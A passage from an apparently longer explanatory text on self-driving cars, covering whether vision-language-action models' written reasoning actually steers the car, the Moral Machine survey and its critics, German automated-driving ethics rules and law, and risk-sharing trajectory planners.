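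The action expert starts with random numbers and refines them in several steps. To train it, engineers take a recorded action a, mix it with random noise ε, and have the network predict the direction from the noise to the action:

zₜ = (1 − t)·ε + t·a, with target a − ε

Here t runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the recorded action). If the driver braked at 3 metres per second squared, a is −3. With noise of +1 and t at one half, the network receives −1 and should output −4. After training on many such examples, it can turn any starting noise into an action that a driver might have taken. One advantage over plain behaviour cloning is that different starting noise can lead to different sensible actions, such as passing on the left or waiting, instead of an average of the two.

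This part of the training is still imitation. The language part learns similarly, by predicting the next piece of text in reference explanations. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) lists Alpamayo R1 among the models that also use reinforcement learning.

Drivers do not leave written reasons for their actions, so the explanations have to be produced another way. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes one method, used for a separate dataset. Google's Gemini model received a camera image and plots of the car's path and speed, and wrote a justification that was not allowed to mention the plots. Such explanations are guesses about a driver's reasons by a model that was shown what the driver did. If someone slowed down because they were lost, Gemini might attribute it to a pedestrian on the pavement.

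Writing the explanation also takes time. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) identifies the reasoning as the main source of delay in Alpamayo 1, followed by the refinement of the action. The delay is roughly

delay = N·w + S·u

where N is the number of pieces of text, w is the time for each one, S is the number of refinement steps and u is the time for each step. As an illustration, 40 pieces of text and 10 steps at 10 milliseconds each would take half a second. Added to a response time of 0.3 seconds, that would turn the near miss with a pedestrian 20 metres ahead of a car doing 30 mph into a collision at about 16 mph. Shorter explanations would reduce the delay but might leave out something important.

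In the tests by Liu and colleagues, writing out reasons did not make Alpamayo safe in rare scenes. Without extra training, Alpamayo R1 had a collision rate of 58.8%, and the later Alpamayo 1.5 did no better, at 61.1%. The extra training that reduced R1's rate used driving paths as its targets, not written explanations, so better reasoning is not the most obvious cause of the improvement.

### Does the explanation control the car?

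*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* describes the path as correctly reflecting the reasoning. Alpamayo's design makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it. The action expert can draw on everything the language part has processed, including the images, the car's recent movement and the explanation, so it could learn to drive from the images alone and ignore the explanation.

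An explanation can match the car's path without having influenced it. If the model writes that it is stopping for a pedestrian and the car stops, the text may have caused the stop, or the image of the pedestrian may have caused both. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* used Gemini to judge whether explanations and actions were consistent, and checked Gemini's judgements against people's. This can expose a model that writes "stop" and drives on, but consistency alone cannot show that the text influenced the action.

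A better test is to keep the images the same, replace "stop for the pedestrian" with "the road is clear" in the explanation, and see whether the planned path changes. If it doesn't, the explanation describes the plan without influencing it. If it does, a mistake in the text could cause a crash that a network using only the images would have avoided. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) takes this general approach.

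Researchers can also change the scene. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) asks Alpamayo 1.5 which visible objects are affecting the car, and separately measures the error in its path when the scene is changed. A model that understands the scene should change its path when a relevant object disappears, but not when an irrelevant one does. It could still pass this test if its written reasons had no effect on its path, because it might drive from the images alone.

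This matters most after a crash. An investigator who reads that the car "slowed for children near the school" might take that as the actual reason it slowed. The brake data and camera images are better evidence, unless changing such sentences is known to change how the car drives.

### Fast control and slow reasoning

Waymo uses its vision-language model only for hints because it considers such models too slow for real-time control and, on their own, poor at judging space. The hints go to a component that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. That component also receives the output of a faster network, which combines camera, lidar and radar readings.

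The delay sets a minimum distance at which a hint can help. Suppose the language model takes two seconds to respond and the car needs another 0.3 seconds to start braking. If only the language model recognized the reason to stop, a car doing 30 mph would need about 44 metres to stop, with the same hard braking as before. At 65 mph it would need about 127 metres. A burning vehicle is usually visible from much further away than that, but a police officer who steps out from behind a truck may not be.

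A slow model can also help train a faster one before the car is on the road. Waymo trains "teacher" models that are too big to run in a car, then trains smaller models to imitate them. The smaller model can respond quickly in situations that the teacher handled well, but it may be no better prepared for situations that the teacher never encountered.

*VILTA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini, a slow model, to make training harder. While a simulated car learned by reinforcement learning, Gemini rewrote the path of a nearby vehicle so that it braked suddenly, cut in or drifted across the centre line. Gemini's delay did not make this less safe, because a simulator can be paused. In difficult traffic on three maps, the trained car had an average crash rate of 34%, against 48% and 57% for cars trained by two other methods. However, *VILTA* chose the troublesome vehicle in the tests by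 the same method as in training, which favours its own car. The results also varied a lot between training runs, and a crash rate of 34% is still very high.

### When there is time to think

Reasoning in words is best suited to unfamiliar scenes. A car stopped in front of an officer giving hand signals can spend two seconds working out what they mean, and a language model's training text may describe situations that no car in the fleet has encountered. But there is little evidence that this works on real roads. Waymo described its fast and slow components in December 2025, and eleven months later its cars were still driving into closed construction zones.

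In an urgent conflict, a reasoning model is likely to produce its explanation after the car should have braked, but it could be useful several seconds earlier. In Santa Monica, for example, it could have recognized the queue outside the school as a place where children get out of cars and suggested a speed of 15 mph before the girl appeared.

Even unlimited time to reason would not resolve a true dilemma, because a language model could write a fluent argument for either choice. Waymo's raters deduct the same two points for a safety problem no matter who is in the way, and the escape program in *CriticalScenes* discards true dilemmas. Neither gives a model a basis for choosing, so someone would have to specify how much each person's risk should count.

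## The Moral Machine and the use of survey answers

A car in a true dilemma needs some measure of how much each person's risk should count, and recordings of human driving rarely provide one. Surveys are another possible source. The best known is the Moral Machine, an online survey in which millions of people chose what a self-driving car should do in imaginary crashes. Researchers have since tried to turn answers like these into decisions a car could make.

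### The trolley problem

The Moral Machine borrows its format from thought experiments that began with the philosopher Philippa Foot in 1967. In the most famous one, a runaway tram is heading for five people. A bystander can pull a switch that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In another, the only way to stop the tram is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Both actions kill one person to save five, but many people who would pull the switch would not push the man.

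In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Nyholm (2023) points out that for many philosophers the "trolley problem" is the question of why the two cases seem so different. Almost nobody approves of a doctor killing a healthy patient to give his organs to five others, although that would also save five people and kill one. Philosophers built these cases to find out which features of an act make it permissible, whereas the surveys about self-driving cars use similar cases to find out whom people would spare.

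### Forty million choices

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, describe a website that they launched in June 2016. In one of its dilemmas, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. If the car stays on course, it kills three elderly people crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy riding in it. Users clicked on the outcome they preferred and moved on to the next dilemma.

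Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and two focused on each of six factors: age, gender, fitness, social status, number of people, and species (humans or pets). The site also randomly varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Awad and colleagues collected 39.61 million decisions from over 2.3 million people, or about 17 each.

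To measure the effect of age, for example, they calculated

effect = P(spared | young) − P(spared | elderly)

A single dilemma can't show why someone chose to save a child, because the child may also have been crossing legally or in a larger group. But the Moral Machine assigned those features at random, so over millions of dilemmas they were about equally common among the young and the elderly, and their influence cancelled out.

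The effect of age was 0.49, which is the difference between the probability that the young survive and the probability that the elderly do. When a young group faces an elderly one, exactly one of them survives, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Users therefore spared the young about 74.5% of the time and the elderly about 25.5%. This could mean that every user favoured the young in about three dilemmas out of four, or that half of the users always saved the young while the other half ignored age. In either case, a car programmed to always spare the young would favour them much more strongly than users did on average.

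Users' three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and younger people over older people. The characters they spared most often were a baby, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. They had weaker preferences for sparing women over men, fit people over large people, and executives over homeless people.

With so many answers, chance hardly affects the worldwide results. The bigger concern is that the users chose to visit the site, and Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not represent any country's population. Of the users, 492,921 gave details such as age, income, religion and politics, and none of these characteristics divided people into groups with opposite preferences. The direction of the worldwide results is therefore probably reliable for this kind of question, even if the exact sizes are not.

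### Differences between countries

Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found that they formed three clusters. The Western cluster included North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster was mostly Latin America, France and places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Respondents in the Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger one for sparing women.

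Some of these differences may be smaller than they look. The researchers rescaled all nine preferences before sorting the countries, so a difference in a weak preference could count as much as one in a strong preference. The smallest national sample was 101 people. If each person made 17 decisions, and two in every 13 focused on age, the group would have made about 260 choices between young and old. The margin of error would then be about 0.1 either way on an effect of 0.49. However, the three clusters held up in several checks, including one that used only the answers of people who had looked at the pictures without reading the descriptions.

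The answers also reflect each society's habits. Users in countries with more economic inequality more strongly preferred to save people of higher status. Users in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally. A car trained on national answers would learn these attitudes, much as a network trained on ordinary traffic can learn to roll through stop signs. It would also have to change its priorities when it crossed a border.

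### A car that other people should buy

The Moral Machine grew out of earlier surveys by three of its researchers. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys of Americans, paying each participant 25 cents. In the first, with 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

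People were less keen on owning such a car. In one survey, 259 people imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they would be to buy each kind of car, on a scale up to 100. The median rating was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because everyone would be better off if all cars minimized deaths, but each person is tempted to ride in one that always protects its passengers.

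Governments could require all cars to minimize deaths, but most participants opposed this. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car fell from 59 without such a law to 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the law could therefore cause more deaths than it prevented. Suppose that self-driving cars would prevent 30,000 deaths a year if everyone used them, and that the law would prevent another 200 by requiring cars to sacrifice their passengers when necessary. If the law deterred just 1% of users, it would lead to 300 deaths, more than the 200 it prevented.

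This is a good reason to consider how people would react to such a rule, but the buying figures are weak evidence of what they would do. Hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless car in 2015, and each question drew attention to a death that a buyer would be very unlikely to face. People who imagine a purchase may also answer differently from people who imagine the crash. In the virtual-reality experiment by Faulhaber and colleagues, about half of the participants consistently drove off the cliff. The conflict is also smaller for robotaxis, since passengers neither buy the car nor choose its software, and there is no passenger to sacrifice when the car is empty.

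### When people may choose equal treatment

The Moral Machine had no option for people who thought a car should ignore age or gender. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether this mattered by asking 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should treat various groups. About half had to favour one group over the other, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. The rest could also choose to treat both groups equally.

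When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but when they could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did. About 80% also chose equal treatment for children and elderly people. Most people still took a side only on whether to save more people or fewer.

In a reply printed with Bigman and Gray's article, the Moral Machine team objected to the wording of the answer options. The first two options mentioned killing one group to save the other, while the third mentioned only treating their lives equally. The team suggested that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the same policy and attract fewer votes. Bigman and Gray had partly tested this in a second study of 843 people, which described the third option as deciding whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment dropped by at least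 16 percentage points on half of the questions, but 92.6% still chose it for gender and 84.7% for social status. The second study also used a different sample, which may explain part of the drop.

The Moral Machine team had unpublished data of its own, from a page that some users saw after their 13 dilemmas. The page had a slider for each of the nine preferences, and users could move a slider to the middle to show that the feature should not matter. Among 585,531 users, equal treatment was the most common choice for gender, fitness and social status, but not for age, where most users still favoured the young. Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier answers, which could have influenced where they left it, but the pattern was similar among users who had moved the slider.

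The two teams therefore agree on more than their exchange suggests. Most people say that gender, fitness and status should not matter when they are given that option, so the Moral Machine's results on those traits do not reliably show what people want from a car. The preference for saving more people appears with every method. The question of age remains unresolved, because most people chose equal treatment in one format and favoured children in the other.

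### From the screen to the road

Each survey answer pairs a situation with a choice, as a demonstration does, so a network could easily learn to predict the answers. But a car never encounters the situations in the survey, which is an extreme form of distribution shift.

In the Moral Machine, everyone in the car's path is certain to die and everyone else is certain to live. Suppose a car can either brake in its lane and hit two pedestrians at low speed, with a 5% chance of killing each, or swerve, brake less effectively and hit one person, with a 15% chance of killing them. A car that followed the survey answers would swerve to save the two, even though swerving would cause 0.15 deaths on average and staying in the lane 0.10. Researchers would have to ask people about risks to learn how they would trade a small risk to two people against a larger risk to one.

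The survey also assumes that the car can identify everyone correctly. Cameras can't detect a person's occupation, and Uber's software in Tempe switched between classifying Elaine Herzberg as a vehicle and as a bicycle. Even a good estimate of age could mislead a car. Suppose software correctly identifies 95% of children and 95% of adults, and 5% of the pedestrians it encounters are children. Of 1,000 pedestrians, it would correctly label about 48 of the 50 children, but it would also label about 48 of the 950 adults as children. About half of the pedestrians the car tried to protect as children would be adults.

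A third difference is that real cars have more than two options. They can brake and steer by any amount, and each combination spreads the risk differently. The tyres also have a limited grip, which braking and steering share:

a² = b² + s²

Here a is the greatest acceleration that the tyres allow, b is the part used for braking and s is the part used for steering. If a is 7 metres per second squared and s is 5, b can be at most 4.9, so a car travelling at 30 mph would need 18 metres to stop instead of 13. According to Nyholm, the philosopher Rebecca Davnall argues that a car in working order should therefore always brake hard in a straight line. "Always" seems too strong, because a small swerve into an empty lane can avoid a collision altogether. But she is right that dilemmas with failed brakes exclude hard braking, which is usually the best response.

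Geoff Keeling, another philosopher whom Nyholm discusses, replies that such dilemmas don't need to be realistic. Physicists use the ideal gas law although no real gas obeys it exactly, and an artificial dilemma can similarly help people work out what they value. This is a good defence of thinking about the cases but a weaker one of using the answers as training data. Physicists know roughly how far real gases depart from the ideal law, but nobody has measured how far people's answers would change if the outcomes were uncertain.

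### Who is responsible, and who decides?

In a 2016 article, Nyholm and his colleague Jilles Smids made two main objections to comparing self-driving crashes with the trolley problem. The first was that a bystander at the switch knows what will happen, while anyone who programs a car has to deal with risks. The second was about responsibility. Philosophy teachers tell students to ignore whether someone would go to prison for pushing the man off the bridge, but after a real crash, people immediately ask who is to blame, as they did in Tempe.

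Responsibility for a danger may also affect who should bear the risk. In the classic trolley cases, everyone on the tracks is equally innocent. Nyholm cites Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm, who both argue that if one person's recklessness creates a danger, it may be fair for that person to bear more of the risk. The Moral Machine varies whether pedestrians cross legally, but that is weak evidence of how much they contributed to the danger. Herzberg was crossing away from a crosswalk, yet a car with working software or an attentive operator would probably have avoided her.

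Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White defend the comparison, arguing that early work on the trolley problem helps distinguish people already involved in a dangerous situation from those who are not. A car that swerves onto the pavement, for example, endangers someone who would otherwise have been safe. Nyholm himself now thinks the comparison is at least indirectly useful, because working out where it fails shows what matters in real crashes. That seems right, but it is a stronger reason for philosophers to study these cases than for engineers to collect votes on them.

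Even a perfect survey would show only what people prefer, and a popular preference can be wrong. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made users choose between black and white pedestrians. The answers might well have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that cars should act on it. The philosopher John Harris, whose criticism Nyholm summarizes, thinks society should settle questions of life and death through careful legal and moral debate, not people's first reactions to cartoons.

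Awad and colleagues argue that governments need to know what people think, because a car that people refuse to accept won't save anyone, and because there would be an outcry if a car sacrificed a child. They do not claim that governments should simply follow the public. They may be right about the outcry, but their argument supports consulting the answers before setting a policy and explaining any departure from them, a step that training a network directly on the answers would skip.

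Another philosopher, Allen Wood, objects that the main moral issue in many trolley cases is how anyone allowed the situation to arise. In the Santa Monica collision, for example, a survey screen that showed the girl already in front of the car would leave out the most useful decision, which was how fast to drive past the queue.

### A car that counts votes

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18,254,285 Moral Machine choices by 1,303,778 people to build a system that predicts how those people would vote on a new dilemma. The researchers intended it only for dilemmas that the car could not avoid and the law did not resolve.

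The system first learns a set of weights for each voter. It describes every outcome as a list of features, such as how many people die and how old they are, and estimates how much the voter cares about each feature. The probability that the voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is

P(x over z) = Φ(β·(x − z))

where β is the voter's list of weights and Φ converts the difference in score into a probability, using the normal distribution. Suppose a voter gives 0.4 to each life saved and an extra 0.3 if the person is a child. Saving two adults and a child scores 1.5, and saving two adults scores 0.8. The difference is 0.7, which gives a 76% chance that the voter prefers the first outcome.

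A car could not consult 1.3 million of these models in a split second, so the researchers combine them into one model in advance. In an emergency, the car only has to score the available outcomes and choose the one with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, within this kind of model, many common voting rules would produce the same winner, so there is no need to agree on which of them to use. MIT Media Lab, where several of the researchers worked, describes the result as a proof of concept.

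The proof concerns how to combine votes and doesn't improve the votes themselves. The system is trained on the Moral Machine's forced choices, so it could learn to favour people of high status even though most users rejected this when they could answer with a slider. It also has little information about each voter. The researchers suggest asking each person to make a few dozen comparisons, but the voters in their data made 14 on average, which is hardly enough to estimate a separate weight for every feature.

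Combining the models involves a moral choice too. Suppose that 60 voters lean slightly towards saving pedestrians over passengers, with a weight of 0.1, and 40 lean the other way, with a weight of −0.3. If engineers averaged the weights, they would get −0.06, and the car would save the passengers even though most voters favoured the pedestrians. That might be fair if the 40 cared more, but a larger weight may only mean that they answered more consistently.

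### The Ethical Decision Head

In *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), Mbrice, Ali and colleagues used far fewer answers to train a network to take over when braking could not prevent a collision. The network chose between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right. It learned from 160 written scenarios, and the researchers kept another 40 for testing. Each scenario was a list of 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and the number of pedestrians in each direction.

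The researchers defined the correct choice as the one that hit the fewest pedestrians. They had two people say which response in each pair was more ethical, and trained a reward model to predict those judgements. The reward model gave each response a score and turned the difference between two scores into a probability, with the formula Sütfeld and colleagues used for choices in virtual reality. The human judgements made up 70% of the reward in training, and basic safety rules made up the rest.

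The network chose correctly in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%) with human feedback, compared with a peak accuracy of 90.3% without it. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the two people who gave feedback rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most lives, and that the network learned this from them.

A fault in training could also explain the results. The network trained with human feedback never swerved left, although that was the correct choice in half of all the scenarios, and a program that always swerved left would have scored about 50%. There is no obvious moral reason to object to swerving left but not right, so a training fault seems more likely. The researchers' own analysis suggests that the reward model was overfitted to noise in the judgements.

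The two accuracy figures are not directly comparable either, because the first comes from the end of training and the second is a peak. No whole number of correct answers out of 40 gives 90.3%, so the researchers must have measured that figure some other way. They acknowledge that with only two raters, they cannot separate a general human tendency from one person's taste.

The researchers trained a second version to follow what they call a Kantian rule, after the philosopher Immanuel Kant, under which the car always stays on course. The network learned the rule reliably, but it could do so without using any information about the scenario, and the researchers treat the result only as a check that their training software worked.

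### Asking language models

Language models can answer the same survey questions, and their answers depend heavily on their training. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on self-interested choices in economic games, and another on choices that balanced self-interest with doing what would be right if everyone did the same. They did not train either version on traffic dilemmas.

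Both versions approved of cars that save more lives, but they gave different answers about buying one. The self-interested version became less willing to buy the car when family members would be at risk, much like the people in the survey by Bonnefon and colleagues. The moral version gave the same answer whoever was in the car, and the original GPT-4o consistently put other people ahead of itself.

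A language model's answer about buying a car isn't evidence of what a buyer would do, because the model has no family to lose. The experiment is more useful as a warning against treating a language model's verdict as neutral. The same model gave different answers depending on which values the researchers had picked to guide the choices in its training. A written answer also isn't evidence of how a model would steer, as the work on Alpamayo's explanations shows.

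### Judgements about ordinary driving

Surveys could be more useful if they covered everyday driving. A research group led by Veljko Dubljević at North Carolina State University has people judge ordinary traffic behaviour, such as running a red light, in stories that vary the driver's intentions, the action and its consequences. Such judgements could help engineers decide which drivers a network should copy, which they can't do from driving data alone. If most people roll through stop signs but think it wrong to do so beside a school, engineers would have a reason to remove recordings of rolling stops beside schools from the training data.

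Researchers could also ask about risk directly. Awad and colleagues note that cars will more often have to divide up a risk of harm than choose a certain victim. A survey could show a car passing a cyclist and let people adjust the gap and see how the chances of hitting the cyclist and an oncoming car change. Engineers could then compare the answers with the gaps drivers actually leave, which they can't do for a choice between three pensioners and a family of three.

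## German law and planners that share out risk

Germany has settled by law some of the questions that the Moral Machine survey put to the public. A driverless car there must put human life before property, and its software may not weigh people by their personal characteristics. The law does not specify how the car should divide a risk between two people. Some engineers have proposed planners that calculate how to divide the risk, while others would give the car fixed duties so that it never has to make that calculation.

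### The Ethics Commission's rules

In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving. A former constitutional judge led the commission, whose 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, a bishop, a consumer advocate and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), sets out 20 rules.

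Under the rules on dilemmas, manufacturers should design cars that drive defensively and anticipate hazards, so that dilemmas do not arise. If harm is still unavoidable, the car must accept damage to property or animals to prevent injury to a person. It must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist on the Commission, defends this last rule in TUM's *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving* by appealing to human dignity.

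Even the rule about property has awkward cases. Hitting a road tanker damages property, but an oil spill could hurt people. The Commission kept the simple rule because software can follow it and it should work in most cases.

One of the Commission's examples is a car on a hillside road that can avoid a group of children only by driving over a cliff. If the car is an empty robotaxi, the rule clearly requires wrecking it. If someone is inside, the Commission says that person has no duty to die for others. It also worries that a programmer who made the choice would take away a decision that belongs to the individual.

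The Commission concluded that no general rule could settle a choice between one life and another. The right decision depends on the situation, including how the people in it behave, and engineers cannot program an answer that is beyond ethical dispute. The Commission wanted an independent public agency to collect lessons from real cases.

### May a car count lives?

The Commission found it harder to decide whether a car's choice may depend on the number of people at risk than whether it may depend on their personal characteristics. In 2006, Germany's constitutional court rejected a law that would have let the military shoot down a hijacked airliner, ruling that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. A car that swerves into one person to save five also seems to sacrifice an innocent person.

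But the Commission saw a difference, because nobody knows who the victims will be when engineers write the software. Suppose a car must hit either one person or a group of five, and each of the six is equally likely to be the one standing alone. Each has a one-in-six chance of being hit if the car always hits the lone person, but a one-in-two chance if it chooses at random between the person and the group. All six would be better off agreeing to the first rule beforehand. The Commission compared this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers everyone's risk in advance.

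The argument depends on everyone benefiting. Someone who walks everywhere may be the lone person on the pavement more often than someone who drives, and so benefit less from the rule or even be put at greater risk by it. The Commission therefore limited the argument to programming that reduces the risk to every road user equally.

Even then, it refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It thought a different answer might be right when several people are already in immediate danger, but its members could not agree. The final rule bans "offsetting" victims against one another but also states that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". An engineer could therefore cite the rule either for or against programming a car to swerve into one person to avoid hitting five.

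Public opinion may offer less guidance than it seems to on whether cars should save the greater number of people. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reads the data behind Bigman and Gray's survey as showing that 81.6% of people in one of its studies preferred equal treatment to saving more lives. A recent book on self-driving dilemmas reports the reverse, that 81.6% preferred saving more lives.

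### What became law

Germany's 2021 law allows Level 4 cars to drive in areas that the authorities have approved. The government's bill, in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), requires each car to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

- Its design must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
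- If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must consider their importance, with human life as the highest priority.
- If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weigh them further by personal characteristics.

A Bundestag committee recommended passing the bill with amendments, but Hölzer lists the same three conditions for the Act. In the third condition, his English version uses "harm" to human life where the bill uses *Gefährdung*, or endangerment. Endangerment suits driving better, because emergencies on the road involve chances of injury and rarely certain deaths.

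These conditions turn the Commission's firmest rules into law, but they leave out its ban on offsetting victims against one another and its rule that people who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who are not involved. The British and UN standards of a careful and competent driver don't settle these points either, because they concern how well a car avoids harm, not whom it may endanger when it can't avoid harm.

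The conditions also leave open how to compare small risks with large ones. Giving life the highest priority would literally mean wrecking a €50,000 car to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of a death, which no driver does. The law has no rule for choosing between a 1% chance of killing one person and certainly breaking another's leg. Hölzer points out that cars can treat people unequally even when nobody intends it, because sensors detect small people such as children less easily. He wants policymakers to decide how much of this inequality is acceptable.

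The bill also requires a car to check any manoeuvre that its human supervisor orders and refuse it if it would endanger someone. That might not have helped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, where the remote agent gave the Waymo car wrong information, not an order. The car's owner must also store data from accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves. The bill lists 13 kinds of data, including speed and acceleration, but leaves out the software's estimate of the risk of each path, which investigators would need to find out why it chose the one it did.

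Hölzer proposes a simpler answer, braking. He points to UN Regulation 157, which allows a lane-keeping system to swerve only if swerving is at least as safe for everyone as braking, doesn't cause a collision with someone else, and doesn't force another vehicle to brake unmanageably hard. If every swerve would hit someone, the car has to stay in its lane and brake.

Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, though he wrote the article as a doctoral student. His main reason is that swerving adds risks the car can't estimate well, especially if it leaves the road. Like Rebecca Davnall's argument for always braking in a straight line, this is a good reason for a default but a weaker one for an absolute rule. Hölzer accepts that the answer could change once software handles the uncertainty better.

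### Adding up everyone's risk

Another approach is to give each possible path a score based on the risk to everyone it affects. The risk to one person is

R = p × h

where p is the probability of a collision and h is the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 for no injury to 1 for death. The planner calculates this for each person on each path, combines the results into one cost and chooses the path with the lowest cost. The method can therefore deal with the uncertainty that the Moral Machine left out.

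The difficult part is how to combine the risks. Suppose a cyclist wobbles into the lane ahead. On path A, the car brakes and stays in its lane. On path B, it brakes and steers across the centre line, where another car is approaching. The figures are invented:

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the cyclist | 0.060 | 0.012 |
| Risk to the car's passenger | 0.005 | 0.032 |
| Risk to the oncoming driver | 0 | 0.032 |
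| Total | 0.065 | 0.076 |
| Highest risk to any one person | 0.060 | 0.032 |

A planner that minimizes total risk chooses A, while one that minimizes the highest individual risk chooses B, because the cyclist's risk on A is nearly twice anyone's risk on B. Engineers could also blend the two rules, giving a weight w to the highest individual risk and 1 − w to the total. The planner then switches from A to B when w exceeds about 0.28. The sensor data doesn't determine w, so an engineer or a regulator has to choose it.

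The choice also depends on estimates that a car can't make very precisely. The cyclist's risk of 0.060 on path A is a 10% chance of a collision multiplied by a harm of 0.6. If the chance is really 13%, the cyclist's risk becomes 0.078 and the total for A rises to 0.083, so choosing the path with the lowest total now means choosing B as well. The switch happens at just under 12%, so software would have to estimate the chance of a collision to within two percentage points, in a fraction of a second, for a cyclist who is already doing something unexpected.

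The harm figure also causes a legal problem. If h for the cyclist is 0.75 instead of 0.6, the totals become 0.080 for A and 0.079 for B, and the planner swerves. An older rider is more likely to die in the same collision, so software that estimated age could reasonably use the higher figure. It would then swerve for a 75-year-old but not for a 25-year-old. This looks a lot like weighing people by a personal characteristic, even though the engineers could say they were only estimating harm accurately. On the safer reading of the law, the car should use one figure for all cyclists.

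Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp published a planner of this general kind in 2023. It minimized risk according to several ethical principles at once, and they argued that it distributed risk fairly. Two critics replied that the planner took some of the principles out of context and that the principles could conflict, according to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026). Such conflicts can arise easily, as in the cyclist example, where two reasonable principles lead to different paths.

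### Looking at the car from outside

Tolksdorf and colleagues also object that the 2023 planner estimated every risk from the car's point of view. Suppose a self-driving car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in. Its software may correctly calculate that the gap is large enough, but the other driver doesn't know what the car is about to do. A manoeuvre that is low-risk according to the car's data is then high-risk given what the driver knows.

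Their own planner, from February 2026, estimates both. It calculates the average risk that the car faces from the road users around it, Jₑ, and the average risk that it poses to them, Jₐ, over a short period ahead. The "collective" cost is

J = (Jₑ + Jₐ)/2

The planner adds penalties for straying from its route, speed or lane and for abrupt movements, then picks the path with the lowest sum. The researchers also tested an "egoistic" version that counted only Jₑ and an "altruistic" one that counted only Jₐ. In the cyclist example, the egoistic version would choose path A, while the altruistic one would choose B, which lowers the risk to other people from 0.060 to 0.044. The collective version counts half the total risk, so it would also choose A, where the total is lowest.

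The three versions ran in 683 simulated scenes, of which 547 were T-junctions, 71 were merges and 65 came from recordings of an American highway. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective one reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic version had the highest overall risk, because it exposed the car to a lot of danger without consistently helping others much more.

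At the T-junctions, the collective version travelled only about 1% less far on average than the egoistic one, while the altruistic version travelled up to 11% less far. In one merging scene, the collective version accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could easily predict what it would do; otherwise, it slowed down and waited for a larger gap.

These results show that the planner does what its designers intended, but not that it would prevent injuries. The percentages refer to the risk scores that the planner minimizes, not to collisions. In the simulation, the other vehicles did not react to the car, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain other drivers were about its movements, because methods for estimating this are still at an early stage. A more predictable car is probably safer, since surprised drivers can react badly, but the simulation did not test that.

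Tolksdorf and colleagues describe the collective planner's behaviour as consistent with human driving because it accepts a little more risk to protect others. They base this on an earlier study by Krügel and Uhl, but they did not compare the planner's paths with those of recorded drivers. At best, this shows that people and the planner both accept some extra risk to protect others. That would be true of a driver who accepts 1% more risk for a stranger and of one who accepts 50% more, although they would drive very differently. The highway scenes came from real traffic, so the researchers could have started by comparing the gaps drivers left with those the planner left.

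The planner also fits the German Commission's reasoning only in part. It lowers some people's risk by raising its passengers' risk, whereas the Commission wanted programming that reduces everyone's risk equally. This difference may matter less over a lifetime. If the percentages applied to injuries, someone who faced half of their risk outside such cars and half inside them might see the first half fall by 15% and the second rise by 8%, for a net reduction of about 3.5%. A passenger who rarely used the road in any other way could end up worse off.

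### Fixed duties

A planner that follows fixed duties avoids most of this arithmetic. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed one such set of rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS requires a car to keep certain distances around it, so that there would be no collisions if everyone followed the rules.

The basic idea for following another car can be derived from the stopping-distance formula. If both cars are travelling at speed v, the gap has to cover the distance travelled before the rear car brakes, plus any difference in braking distance:

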